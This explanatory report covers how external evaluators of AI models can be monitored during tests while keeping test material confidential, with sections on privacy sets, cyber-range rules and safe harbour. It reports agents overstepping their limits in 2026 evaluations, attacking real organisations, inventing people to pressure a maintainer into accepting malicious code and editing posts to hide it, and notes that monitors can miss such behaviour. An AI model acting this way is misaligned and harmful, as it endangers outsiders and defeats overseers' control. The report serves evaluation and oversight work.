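# Monitoring external evaluators of AI models during a test while keeping their tests confidential

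## What each side needs to know and to hide in an external evaluation

In an external evaluation, an outside organisation, called the external evaluator, tests a company's AI model, usually to find out what it can do, what dangerous help it might give, or whether its safeguards hold up. The company, called the model owner, controls access to the model. The evaluator may be a research group, a testing firm or a government institute. Before the work starts, the two normally agree on bounds, which are limits on what the evaluator, its staff and the agents it runs may do. (An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser.) The owner may want assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the bounds. The evaluator wants to keep its questions, methods and interim findings from the owner, because a company that has seen a test can prepare for it. This interest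 is called evaluator confidentiality, and monitoring the evaluator's work puts it at risk.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a testing group has written 300 questions about laboratory work with viruses and wants to put them to a model a few weeks before its release. The group first has to agree to the model owner's terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), its evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, receive access to an early version of the model, and submit anything they want to publish for OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's sample contract terms treat the outputs of an unreleased model, and any work the evaluator produced by using it, as OpenAI's confidential information.

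The owner then gives the group access to its application programming interface (API), a service that takes in text over the internet and returns the model's reply. A short program on the group's computer sends the first question. Encryption protects the question on its way, but the owner's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The server then sends back the model's answer. The program saves the answer, marks it against an answer key that never leaves the group's computer, and sends the next question. By the end, the owner's machines have handled all 300 questions and the model's answers, but not the answer key, the marking scheme or the score. An expert with the questions could still probably reconstruct much of the key.

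Tests of agents expose more than this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contrasts the older question-and-answer format with tests in which a model works through a task inside a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and tracks its progress. Typically, the model proposes a command, and the harness runs it in a test environment on the evaluator's side and sends the result back in the next prompt. The owner's servers therefore receive the task and a running account of the attempt, including whatever the agent has learned about the evaluator's environment.

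### Who does the testing, and how far into the model they can see

Few organisations do this work on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, among other things. SecureBio has a test of virology skills, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular tests hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments.

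Nearly all external evaluation depends on the owner's consent. Safety testing relies on companies voluntarily working with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and even a government institute can be refused access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an owner that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation without penalty, which leaves the evaluator little leverage to negotiate confidentiality. They add that a badly drafted legal requirement could instead shift the advantage to the evaluator and put the owner's security at risk.

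What an evaluator can do also depends on its level of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read outputs, without any view of the model's internals. It can include the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before its answer) or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests.
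- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and can let the evaluator train the model further on its own data.
- White-box access opens the internal states in full, along with the training signals that would change them.

Most evaluators work at the first level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most had only black-box API access, often the same access as any paying customer. A few have since gained more. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. OpenAI signed agreements with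 four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Owners limit evaluators' access because each deeper level reveals more about the model. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even plain API access has let outsiders extract training data and copy a model's abilities into another model. The paper's experiments suggest that the depth of access an auditor needs depends on the question. They used small neural networks as auditors, and varied how far into the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching an owner who reports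 the model's response to some other input in place of the real one. When the task was to detect lies by four open language models, seeing a first hidden layer was crucial, but seeing more layers was not. The targets in the first two tasks were small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, an evaluator probably doesn't need full access to do the job.

### What the owner's servers handle by default

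Deeper access to a model does not by itself keep the evaluator's tests confidential. An owner can offer even white-box tools through an API, which keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) on the owner's servers, but the evaluator's work then runs on those servers too and is exposed to the owner. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to run a copy of the model on machines it controls. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no external evaluator that has received a frontier model's readable weights in order to protect a benchmark.

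The main thing at risk is the test set, meaning the questions or tasks the evaluator gives the model, along with their answers. If test items or close variants of them get into training data, the model's later scores are misleading. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally, because logged traffic may end up in a training run.

How long the text stays with the owner depends on the owner's rules. By default, OpenAI can keep API customers' content in its abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, which cites the company's documentation. Zero data retention is the owner's promise to delete inputs and outputs once it has served a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that staff cannot review the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual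 abuse material, which the company keeps for review and reporting. While a request is being served, automated safety checks still run on it, and the question is in readable form on the owner's machine.

Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether model owners applied zero data retention to external evaluations, and whether anyone could verify that they kept to it. That November, OpenAI answered the first question for itself by listing "zero-data retention where needed" among the things it gives evaluators. It is still unclear whether anyone can verify compliance. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, a model owner, accept that contracts and no-logging arrangements have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but stress that these arrangements require trust and could fail to prevent an inadvertent leak.

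Some benchmark makers have organised their test sets around this doubt. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, keep a "semi-private" portion for models they can reach only through a company's API. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that portion and withheld the fully private one. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has stricter rules. Whoever runs the model must agree to use the private items only for the requested evaluation, and not to train on them or inspect them manually. Under these rules, the private test should not go ahead without an adequate guarantee.

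### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. I_M is everything the model owner knows, and I_E is everything the evaluator knows. Each party has a private set (P_M for the owner, P_E for the evaluator), which is the part of its knowledge it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, which is the information it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. The evaluator's required set, R_E, is therefore a subset of I_M, and the owner's, R_M, is a subset of I_E.

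A privacy problem exists when one side's private set overlaps with the other side's required set, that is, when P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. The problem is mutual if both overlaps exist. "Information" here covers facts, access to things such as models and datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances, for instance that a figure is accurate.

A small invented case shows how the sets work.

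| Item | Who holds it | Holder wants it private | Other side requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Owner | Yes | No |
| Identifier of the model version | Owner | No | Yes |
| Next-word probabilities | Owner | Yes | Yes |
| Test questions and answer key | Evaluator | Yes | No |
| Description of security controls | Evaluator | No | Yes |
| Log of the evaluator's actions | Evaluator | Yes | Yes |

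The model's owner needs to hide the weights and the probabilities (its private set, P_M), but the evaluator needs the probabilities, along with the version identifier (its required set, R_E). The evaluator needs to hide the test material and the action log (P_E), but the owner needs the log, along with the security description (R_M). This is a mutual privacy problem because each side needs something the other has to hide.

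Some items in such a table are easy to settle. An arbitrary version number lets the evaluator identify the model it tested without revealing how the owner built it. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement might be enough to cover the probabilities. METR (2026) has published a description of its own security controls, which an owner can read without learning any test questions. It describes a codename for each unreleased model, transcripts that only authorised researchers can open, and automatic alerts for unusual access to data.

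The log is harder to classify because a full record of what the evaluator did includes the prompts it sent, so whoever gets the log also gets the test questions. The owner has no direct need to read those questions, and the table does not list them in its required set. Set notation does not capture this problem because it treats each item as separate, when one item can contain another. Bucknall and colleagues note that the owner's wish to confirm that evaluators are staying within bounds may indirectly lead it to observe them, which could reveal the test set.

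The owner needs only an assurance that the evaluator has crossed no bound, which the evaluator has no reason to keep secret. If the owner could believe this assurance without seeing the log, what the owner needs to know would no longer overlap with what the evaluator needs to hide. That depends on whether anyone can produce an assurance that the owner will accept and that contains no test material. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, cryptographic methods, or enclaves (hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read), but regard all of these as future work.

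One argument for letting the owner see the test is that the owner often knows best how to draw out the model's abilities. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but reply that an owner can give most of that help by sharing more about the model, without learning the test. The evaluator may then waste some time rediscovering what the owner already knew, but they think independence is worth the lost time.

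### Assurance while the test is running

Dangerous-capability tests often involve requests that the owner's ordinary terms of use forbid. The owner may therefore offer evaluators a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend them for good-faith testing within set limits. An owner that makes this promise will want to know that the testing stays within those limits. It could check afterwards, but Bucknall and colleagues claim that it may also want some assurance "while the evaluation is ongoing", and that providing this may require observing the evaluator's actions.

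The paper hedges both halves of the claim and gives no example of an owner making the demand. Later events make the claim more plausible. After agents in two outside evaluations strayed onto the public internet in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it sets expectations for monitoring and stop conditions in third-party tests.

An API already lets the model's owner, in principle, read every prompt and reply, and so catch an evaluator asking about a forbidden topic. The owner would not see what the evaluator's staff do with the answers, and would learn of an agent's effects on other computers only from what the harness reports back.

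After-the-fact review, which means checking records once the evaluation is over, can establish what happened and support a penalty or a refusal of future access. This is enough for some bounds, such as an agreed number of queries, because a breach can be corrected later. But if an agent breaks into a stranger's server, or a staff member passes on instructions for making a pathogen, a review cannot undo it. Real-time monitoring, which means observing activity early enough to stop it, can prevent such harm or cut it short. In one of the July cases, the UK institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers and the institute contained the activity within about an hour, although the evaluation had started three days earlier.

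The evaluator can hold back records meant for a later review until it has retired the test items, when there is little left to protect. But a monitor that has to act during the run deals with items still in use, so a model owner that wants the power to halt a test must either see some of them or rely on someone else to see them.

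## How evaluations have gone out of bounds

Whoever watches a test while it runs needs to know what to watch for. An evaluation can break its bounds in four ways:

- The evaluator's staff do something the agreement does not allow, such as asking about a forbidden topic or passing on dangerous answers.
- Someone outside the evaluation gets hold of the evaluator's credentials (the passwords or keys that open the model), through theft or a leak.
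- Someone uses the evaluator's access to copy the model, or to learn how its owner built it.
- The agent under test acts on computers or people outside the test environment.

The public evidence for these concerns is very uneven. Since April 2026, agents running on models from three owners have acted out of bounds in the test environments of two outside evaluators. The other three concerns rest mostly on argument and on incidents unrelated to evaluation.

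### Breaches by people

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Its main product is an "Access–Risk Matrix", which gives indicative ratings of the severity of seven categories of security risk for each of six types of evaluator access, from sending prompts to using the owner's computing infrastructure.

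Hurel and colleagues link even prompting a model and reading its outputs to three of the seven categories: bypassing the model's safeguards, copying the model by training another on its answers (distillation), and working out how the owner built it. They conclude that owners should fit protections to each evaluation rather than impose a blanket restriction.

The paper's advice on the evaluator's own security is mostly ordinary good practice. Each person should have the least access the work requires, the evaluator should hold as little data as possible, and access should end when the work does. The owner and the evaluator should both plan as if an intruder had already got in. The paper assigns each control to one or both of them. It gives special attention to stolen credentials and to access that stays open too long, because either can make the other risks worse.

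The paper illustrates each category with a real case, but few of these cases involve anything like an evaluation.

| Risk | Example in Hurel and colleagues | Connection to external evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used automated queries to distil its models | None: alleged abuse of the API |
| Reconstruction of the owner's methods | US indictment of a former Google employee over AI trade secrets | None: the owner's own employee |
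| Manipulation of the model | WormGPT, a criminal tool built on an open model | None |
| Safety bypass | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed private data | None: a flaw in a product |
| Stolen credentials | Theft of access tokens for a sales chatbot | None: business software |
| Accidental exposure | The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model | Close: Meta had given it to approved outside researchers |
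| Access left open | A folder of Anthropic training guidance that a contractor left open | None: a contractor's error, with no known misuse |

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from evaluations. None of their seven examples shows an evaluator's employee deliberately exceeding the agreed scope. The LLaMA leak might come closest. The paper treats it as an accident, but someone put the weights on a public file-sharing network. If that person was an approved recipient, the leak was a breach by someone the model's owner had trusted.

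The closest recent case of access through a third party involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that a few members of a Discord channel guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. An employee of an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped make the breach possible. Fortune (2026) relayed the claim that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the breach had not affected the company's own systems.

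These reports describe a contractor and a vendor, but something similar could happen with an evaluator. Anthropic's servers presumably answered the group's requests, so the company would have had both the model traffic and the account activity. Yet if the reports are right, the group kept using the model for about two weeks. A check on who was logging in, and from where, might have stopped them much sooner. Such a check doesn't involve reading prompts, so an owner could apply it to an evaluator's account without learning anything about the test.

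Hurel and colleagues deliberately excluded the fourth kind of breach. They recognise that a model can misbehave without an attacker, but their framework covers only risks that people cause or amplify. When it was published in May 2026, an agent in an outside evaluator's test environment had already attacked a real organisation, and neither the evaluator nor the model's owner had noticed.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

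The most detailed public account of an agent leaving its bounds is the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find protected data. UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

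The institute had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also switched off the owners' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but there was no comparable barrier between the agents and the outside world. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the incident, found this the most surprising part of it.

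The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI says the prompt identified these networks and named several systems as off limits. The prompt did not, however, explain how the agents could use the internet or forbid them to manipulate people. A mistake in some prompts also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. The institute does not think the mistake fully explains the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the correct instructions.

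In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two came from a single run, so the other 17 came from nine Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth of that model's runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left messages and accounts online that agents in other runs then found and used, which connected runs that should have been independent.

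The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was careful. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises the institute's technical report, notes that some of the agents' code ran on outside systems built to handle untrusted code safely.

#### How long it took to notice

Data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

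Detection was much slower. The institute dates the unsanctioned behaviour to 25 to 28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. Willison describes a timeline of the most serious run that covers 34.5 hours. The institute had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and Chaos Labs reports that no separate model was approving or blocking the agents' actions. Afterwards, staff had to go through 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, first with automated screening and then manually.

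During the breach, the institute had the network traffic and the transcripts, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, had the account activity, much of it public. The institute caught the breach through the traffic, partly by luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. One user warned in the discussion that the code contained malware while the agent was still active, possibly before anybody at the institute knew of the problem. The agent responded by editing its earlier posts to look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein sees this as a reason to keep independent logs that an agent cannot alter.

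Anthropic and OpenAI would have had the model traffic if the institute reached the models through their APIs, as is usual. The published accounts do not make clear whether either company was monitoring it. OpenAI writes that the institute told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. That suggests OpenAI's own systems had not detected Sol's part in the incident, or that nobody had acted on the detection.

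#### Whether the owner could have stopped it sooner

Someone reading the transcript of the most serious run live would have had a day or more to notice the agent inventing people, so monitoring by Anthropic could have shortened the breach. But Anthropic would have needed to know which systems belonged to the test, because the institute wanted to see an agent attack a network. The institute already knew which systems those were and could have done the same monitoring without revealing anything more about its test.

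A monitor might also not have understood what it was reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with several models in a simulation that could not affect the real internet. Mythos 5 often concluded on weak evidence that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. For example, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such files too.

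When the models continued the attack, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people in between 11% and 57% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor that relies on a model to acknowledge that it is doing harm would therefore miss many cases. Järviniemi and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. These are reasons to check what an agent does and which systems it touches, as well as what it writes about its intentions.

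Instructions did not reliably stop the attacks either. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 resumed, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The agent kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction might work better in the prompt itself, where an evaluator would normally put it.

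Other models have shown the same problem as Mythos 5. In a second experiment with 100 invented scenarios, six of the eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The rates may not carry over to real evaluations, because the scenarios were simulated and some models showed signs of knowing they were in a test.

#### What the institute changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, add real-time monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions, and reconsider how it designed the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

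The breach also led the institute to give up some confidentiality. To investigate, it agreed with Anthropic to let a few researchers on each side study the full transcripts, and to give a wider group copies without the sensitive parts. It also arranged for METR to have the transcripts. If a model attacks a third party during a test, its owner has a strong claim to see the transcript, including the test material. An evaluator that wants to keep its material private therefore has its own reasons to catch an agent early when it goes out of bounds.

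### The Irregular incidents

The UK institute knew that its agents were online, but an open internet connection in the environment built by the testing company Irregular went unnoticed for months.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own past evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model working in or with Irregular's environment had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest incident dated from April.

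Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently from one another as evidence to the contrary emerged. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases.

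Irregular had also been testing models for other companies. On 29 July it told OpenAI that models in one of its tests had reached the internet, and that one of them had attacked a real website whose domain name happened to match the fictional target's. A week later, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), which named Irregular as the partner.

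Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. The company's staff normally check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but here they missed a little-known domain. That account does not fit easily with Anthropic's, which describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios, only one of which depended on a shared name. All three involved the open connection, which is probably the better explanation.

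#### Who could have noticed

Anthropic already had the evidence of its incidents. Its staff found them by reviewing transcripts, the oldest of which had been available for about three months. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

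Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The quickest response came from a public software registry, whose security systems automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Mythos 5 published it, but fifteen real systems had already run it by then.

It is harder to judge what the other two owners could have done. Irregular alerted OpenAI, so the evaluator's records were evidently good enough to find the breach once someone looked. OpenAI's account does not give the date of the attack or say what its own logs showed, so it is impossible to tell how much time live monitoring would have saved. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) challenged the adequacy of Meta's real-time anomaly detection and of its process for authorising weaker safeguards during tests.

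Irregular argues that these breaches were hard to spot. It typically runs thousands of simulations within two or three days, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test also contain many permitted attacks, which ordinary security tools flag along with any forbidden ones. Irregular thinks a useful monitor has to account for how the particular evaluation works.

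If a monitor had wrongly flagged just 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, staff would have had to check about 1,400 false alarms to find six real cases. A monitor that knew more about each test would presumably do better, but an evaluator trying to keep its tests from the model's owner would then have a reason not to let the owner run the monitor.

The Irregular cases had a much simpler warning sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both believed that these tests had no internet access, so any successful connection to an outside address should have raised an alarm, whatever the agent was trying to do. A monitor could have detected one without reading the test questions. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on the summer's incidents, recommends that during a run evaluators keep network records and transcripts good enough to identify a violation promptly. In the Irregular cases, the network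 record alone would probably have been enough. It would have been less decisive at the UK institute, where agents were allowed online and a monitor would have had to separate acceptable destinations from the rest.

### What owners now ask of evaluators

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of third-party testing. The review was to cover monitoring, stop conditions, isolation, credential handling and incident reporting, as well as how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies to work on shared practices.

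Irregular promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. One of Irregular's early lessons is that companies should agree in advance on how they will share transcripts and other evidence after an incident, so that they don't have to negotiate this during one.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify the isolation before each one. API keys should stay outside the test environment so that an agent cannot leak them. The evaluator should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it isn't. Prompts should state limits as instructions,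 such as "do not use the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can turn out to be false.

The evaluator is also expected to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and if a run goes outside that scope, it should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic has built a similar system for its internal tests, with a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect.

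Under these terms, the evaluator monitors its own test. This helps keep the test confidential, because the evaluator can give its monitor all the detail it needs without sharing any more with Anthropic. But Anthropic gets less assurance, since it has to trust that the monitor is running and that someone will act on its flags. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic wants to work out with the evaluator beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The evaluator will probably have to reveal more about the test in that discussion.

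## Setting bounds that can be checked during a run

Anthropic's new terms require an evaluator to give its monitor the scope of the exercise. A phrase such as "responsible security research" would not help much, because logs don't show whether research is responsible. A monitor can check a rule only if the rule refers to something recorded in the logs, such as an account, a network address or a number of requests, and states the point at which it goes out of bounds. For example, the security firm Praetorian tests clients' networks under its *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, which limit password spraying (trying a common password on many accounts) to one attempt per account per hour. Anyone with the login records can check compliance by counting the attempts.

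### Rules of engagement in security testing

Organisations often hire outsiders to attack their networks and find weak points. Before the test, the two sides agree on rules of engagement, which authorise the testers to do things the organisation normally forbids and set limits on how they do them. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, includes a template for these rules.

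Under NIST's template, the rules list the addresses the testers may attack and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone. NIST wants the rules to state forbidden acts in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". Each tester should have a separate account, which the organisation can monitor and close when the test ends. The rules should also give the addresses of the testers' machines, so security staff can tell the test from a real attack.

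Most of this also applies to AI evaluation. An important difference is that the client in an ordinary network test owns the targets and can permit an attack on them. A model owner can let an evaluator use its model for hacking, but it can't permit attacks on anyone else's computers. NIST advises that any other party running part of the network must usually consent in writing too. An evaluator that rents its test machines from a cloud company may therefore need that company's agreement as well as the model owner's.

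The tested side can have obligations too. In its *Rules of Engagement*, Microsoft tells teams that request a security review not to enable automatic blocking, and not to change the running application until the test is complete. A model owner could likewise promise not to change the model version during the test, and to prevent its abuse-detection software from automatically suspending the evaluator's accounts.

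### Eight rules for one cyber evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network of 40 machines. Four staff will run the test over ten days. The harness sits on a separate computer, which calls the owner's API and passes the model's commands to the test machines. The evaluator plans 60 runs of up to 2,000 steps, with one request to the model per step, which makes at most 120,000 requests. The two sides might agree on these rules:

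| Rule | Signal of a breach | Who already holds the signal | Does checking it require reading test content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the four named staff use the model, each with their own key, from two listed addresses | A request with another key or from another address | Owner | No |
| 2. At most 20,000 requests a day and 130,000 in total, with none after day ten | A count above the limit, or a later request | Owner | No |
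| 3. Within the test network, agents connect only to the 40 listed machines, and never to the scoring server | A connection to any other internal address | Evaluator | No |
| 4. Test machines do not connect to the internet | A successful connection to an outside address | Evaluator | No |
| 5. API keys stay off the test machines | The text of a key in a file or in network traffic | Evaluator | Only by a program that searches for the key |
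| 6. Transcripts stay on one server, and only the four staff open them | Another account in the access log, or a bulk copy | Evaluator | No |
| 7. Requests concern only attacks on the simulated network | A prompt or reply on another subject | Both | Yes |
| 8. Nobody trains another model on the outputs | A training job that uses the transcripts | Evaluator | Yes, and even that may not settle it |

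A monitor can check five of the eight rules (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) without reading any test content. For rule 5, a program has to search the material for a known string of characters, but nobody has to look at the material unless the program finds that string. Rules 7 and 8 are the difficult ones for an evaluator that wants to keep its test confidential.

However, the owner can check only the first two of the five easier rules by itself, because it lacks the signals for the other three. For those, it depends on the evaluator to report a breach or pass on the records.

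The wording of a rule affects how much a monitor has to read. If rule 3 prohibited "attacks" on unlisted machines, the monitor would have to judge whether each connection was an attack. Because it prohibits connections to them, the monitor only has to check each address against a list. But the rule also forbids some harmless activity, so the evaluator has to work out beforehand which addresses its agents will need.

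Rule 4 counts only successful connections because ordinary software often tries to reach the internet for updates, so the firewall will block many harmless attempts. If the test needs internet access, the agreement should list the permitted destinations and what agents may do at each. The UK institute's prompt in July did not explain this. The evaluator could send all web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that inspects each request, and set it to allow downloads from a code-sharing site but block uploads. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, but it could usually distinguish downloads from uploads by the type of request.

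The first two rules give imperfect protection against stolen keys. A thief who used a key from an unlisted address would set off an alarm at once, but one who had broken into the evaluator's own network might not. The limit in rule 2, set about 8% above the planned maximum to allow for retries, would expose a thief who ran large jobs but miss one who used the key sparingly. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically, which would make both rules harder to break.

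#### Subject matter and copying

To apply rule 7, both sides need a shared list of what counts as off-topic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, recommends clear definitions of acceptable and unacceptable content for adversarial testing. An owner could enforce part of this list with software it already runs. For example, it could turn off its cyber classifier for the evaluator's accounts but leave its biological-weapons classifier on. That classifier would then block a request about pathogens without any employee reading the rest of the test.

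This would not work for every subject. For example, a monitor needs the names and addresses used in the simulation to tell an attack on the simulated company from an attack on a real one, but those details are part of the confidential test.

The ban on copying the model is the hardest rule to check. Hurel and colleagues suggest that owners review query patterns and that contracts prohibit "distillation-style" logging during the evaluation. But an evaluator normally logs every reply as evidence for its results, and those logs could also be used to train another model. Any copying might happen months after the test, on computers that neither side is monitoring. The volume limit and transcript restrictions reduce the opportunity, although 130,000 replies may still be enough to teach a smaller model some of the larger one's skills. Real-time monitoring can therefore do little to enforce the ban,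 and the owner has to rely mainly on the contract.

### Making safe harbour depend on the bounds

Clear rules also help determine when a model owner's promise of safe harbour applies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed such promises for independent researchers who test released models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

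Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make researchers a legal promise and a technical one. In the legal promise, the company would agree not to bring claims under US anti-hacking and copyright law, and would waive any terms of use that prohibited the research. In the technical promise, it would agree to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any that it had penalised wrongly. Both promises would cover only researchers who followed the company's published rules for testing and reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues argue that this would not protect malicious users, because anyone claiming protection would have to justify their conduct afterwards.

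The rules for contracted evaluators can be much more specific. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that the agreement specify which activities safe harbour protects and when the protection ends. They think this can strengthen the limits on evaluators, who would lose their protection if they went out of scope. Brundage and colleagues would also make safe harbour conditional, but on compliance with established best practice.

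If any breach ended the protection completely, an evaluator that accidentally exceeded its request limit would have a reason not to report it, and in the cyber example the evaluator holds most of the evidence. The agreement could avoid this by removing protection only for the act that broke the rule, and by keeping it for accidental breaches that the evaluator reports promptly. The agreement should also cover breaches by agents. It could reasonably hold the evaluator responsible if it failed to run the agreed controls, but keep the protection if the controls were running and the agent got around them.

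The owner's promise covers only civil claims by the owner, so it cannot prevent a criminal prosecution or a lawsuit from a company that the agent attacked. Under the wording Longpre and colleagues suggest, the owner would at least make it known that the evaluator had acted in good faith.

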